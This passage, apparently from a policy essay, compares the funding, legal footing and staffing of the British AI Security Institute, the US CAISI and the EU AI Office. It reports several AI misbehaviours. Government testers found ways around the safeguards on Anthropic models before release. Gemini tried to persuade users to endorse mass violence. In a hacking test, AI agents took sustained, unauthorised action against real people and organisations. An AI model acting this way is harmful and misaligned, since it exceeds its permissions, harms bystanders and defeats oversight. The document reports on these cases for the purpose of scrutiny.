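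In a House of Lords exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws before the release, but the institute could not have delayed it if they remained. Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide whether legislation is needed.

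### The American centre

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department new work on testing AI systems. The next month the department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because it belonged to an agency with its own legal authority and budget. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

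CAISI's purpose changed along with its name. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out plans for it to speed up the global adoption of American AI and to analyse leading Chinese models. The same small centre would also lead American testing of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Some of the old work continued. The British and American institutes had tested models together in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

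The centre's budget was $10 million in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post. The British institute's £60 million is about eight times as much. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million to CAISI. NIST could therefore have spent less on CAISI without going against the statement. The president did not sign the law until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the financial year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

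Political support for a bigger CAISI budget has grown. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources. In April, House members asked for full funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The administration's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. (The $11 million presumably includes a little money from elsewhere in NIST.) But the same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that Congress had added, so CAISI could gain staff while the rest of NIST lost them. The request isn't binding, and as of June the House and Senate had yet to agree on a figure.

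On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for the government to test advanced models' hacking abilities before release. Developers who volunteer give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order adds to government testers' work, but only Congress can increase their funding, and the next president can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

A law would be harder to reverse. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat, devotes a section to CAISI. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a company that writes about AI compliance, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That would be ten times the 2026 allocation. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money in its spending laws and could approve less.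 The company's claim that the draft would make CAISI a "funded mandate" is therefore too optimistic.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office within its own staff by a decision in January 2024. The Office is therefore no more independent than the British institute, but its powers come from a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

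Companies must also tell the Commission once they realise that a model they are building will be among the most advanced, so the Office doesn't have to wait for an invitation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its powers only if these fail. This is sensible with companies that mostly cooperate, as long as they believe the Office could win a dispute.

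The EU AI Office may have too few staff to supervise general-purpose AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. Even if everyone in the two teams and all the new hires did this work, the total would be 110.

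### Donors paying for a regulator's tests

The AI Act covers the risk that a model will manipulate people, but according to Founders Pledge, the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the relevant standards. Founders Pledge therefore gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, which is developing manipulation tests for a consortium that works with the Office. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force to run such tests and produce the measurements the Office needed before August.

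FAR.AI had already shown that such tests can change a product. It found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse violence but would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

The two grants total $700,000, which would pay for about one and a half expert staff for a year at the rates in AVERI's budget. The Commission could easily afford that, but it probably lacked time, because public bodies hire and award contracts slowly and the August date was fixed. Donors are useful in such cases, although Founders Pledge has an interest in believing so.

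The Office's duty to enforce the Act has no end date, but a six-month task force that began in the first half of 2026 will be over by the end of the year. FAR.AI's tests will need new scenarios as models change, and someone will have to check that the scores are still valid. Founders Pledge does not say who will do this work. The Office could pay the same teams under contract, as it already pays METR for advice, or train its own staff to run the tests. If it does neither, it may have to find another donor or rely on old tests.

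Old tests would be a serious weakness in a dispute. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would hire lawyers to examine how recently anyone had checked the test, and probably who had paid for it. Donors could reduce this risk by making the handover part of the grant, requiring the Office's staff to run the whole test themselves at least once before the money ends and to name the budget that will pay for it afterwards. In Avahan's handover, too, better-prepared programmes tended to do better.

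### How hard each legal footing is to undo

Government bodies can depend on an executive decision, a budget line or a statute for their existence or powers, and most depend on more than one of these.

| Footing | Example | Who can undo it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | Biden's 2023 order on AI | The president alone | Trump revoked it on his first day in office |
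| Budget line | £60 million a year for the British institute | Ministers, at the next budget or sooner | Ministers added £120 million within a year of publishing the plan |
| Statute | The EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the Commission | They delayed the rules for high-risk systems less than nine months after the proposal |

The delay in the last row shows that even a statute can change fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and by early August 2026 these had postponed the rules on high-risk AI, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. But the change took place in public, which gave opponents time to object, a protection that Biden's order lacked. Lawfare also notes that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose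 models.

A statute protects an agency's powers better than it protects the staff who use them. Narayan gave an example in his October speech. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in British mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A government that dislikes the AI Act could similarly leave the law alone and oppose new posts at the AI Office, which would attract much less attention than trying to repeal the Act.

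The British institute already has money and experts, so a short law would add a lot. It could require the institute to test the most advanced models and require companies to give it access. The AI Office mainly needs posts that don't depend on each year's budget negotiations. CAISI needs both a law like this and secure posts, and the discussion draft would only partly provide them.

### What state ownership costs

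Governments compete with AI companies for the same people but can rarely match their salaries. The MPs' committee said the British institute's access to talent must be protected and strengthened. The institute has still recruited over a hundred technical experts, so interesting work and early access to models must make up for some of the difference in pay. Its leadership has been less stable, though not necessarily because of pay. Beaumont had been there only a few months when he wrote his review of 2025, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete was the director.

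A body that tests whether AI can help build weapons can't publish everything it learns, and national security gives officials an easy excuse to withhold more than they need to. The British institute's record is mixed. Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and then offered a date when members were away. But the institute did disclose an embarrassing failure. During a routine hacking test, its AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report and later an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Narayan also reported the incident to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Public ownership has an advantage here, because a minister has to answer MPs'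 questions about the institute, while a private evaluator answers mainly to its board and donors.

Private donors can move much faster than governments. When the library of tests built on Inspect ran short of money in 2025, individual donors covered the gap with $50,000. Congress took almost four months of the 2026 financial year to settle CAISI's funding, and the AI Office has to wait for the 2027 budget to learn whether it can hire. But government money can last longer. The British institute has a four-year plan, whereas Apart's task force had six months.

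Politics and reorganisation both create uncertainty for the institutes. The British and US governments each removed the word "safety" from their institute's name in 2025, within four months. By September 2026 Narayan held posts in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but at the end of November the British institute's website still listed it under DSIT.

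The EU faces foreign pressure because many of the companies it regulates are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price", according to Soares. Officials deciding whether to fine an American AI developer will have to consider retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI.

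Governments also want things from the companies they test. Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but ministers may be less keen to publicise damaging test results about companies whose help they are counting on. So far the institute has been willing to give unwelcome warnings. Its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham, who was already planning to campaign on the issue, published the letter. A warning that contradicted government policy would be a harder test.
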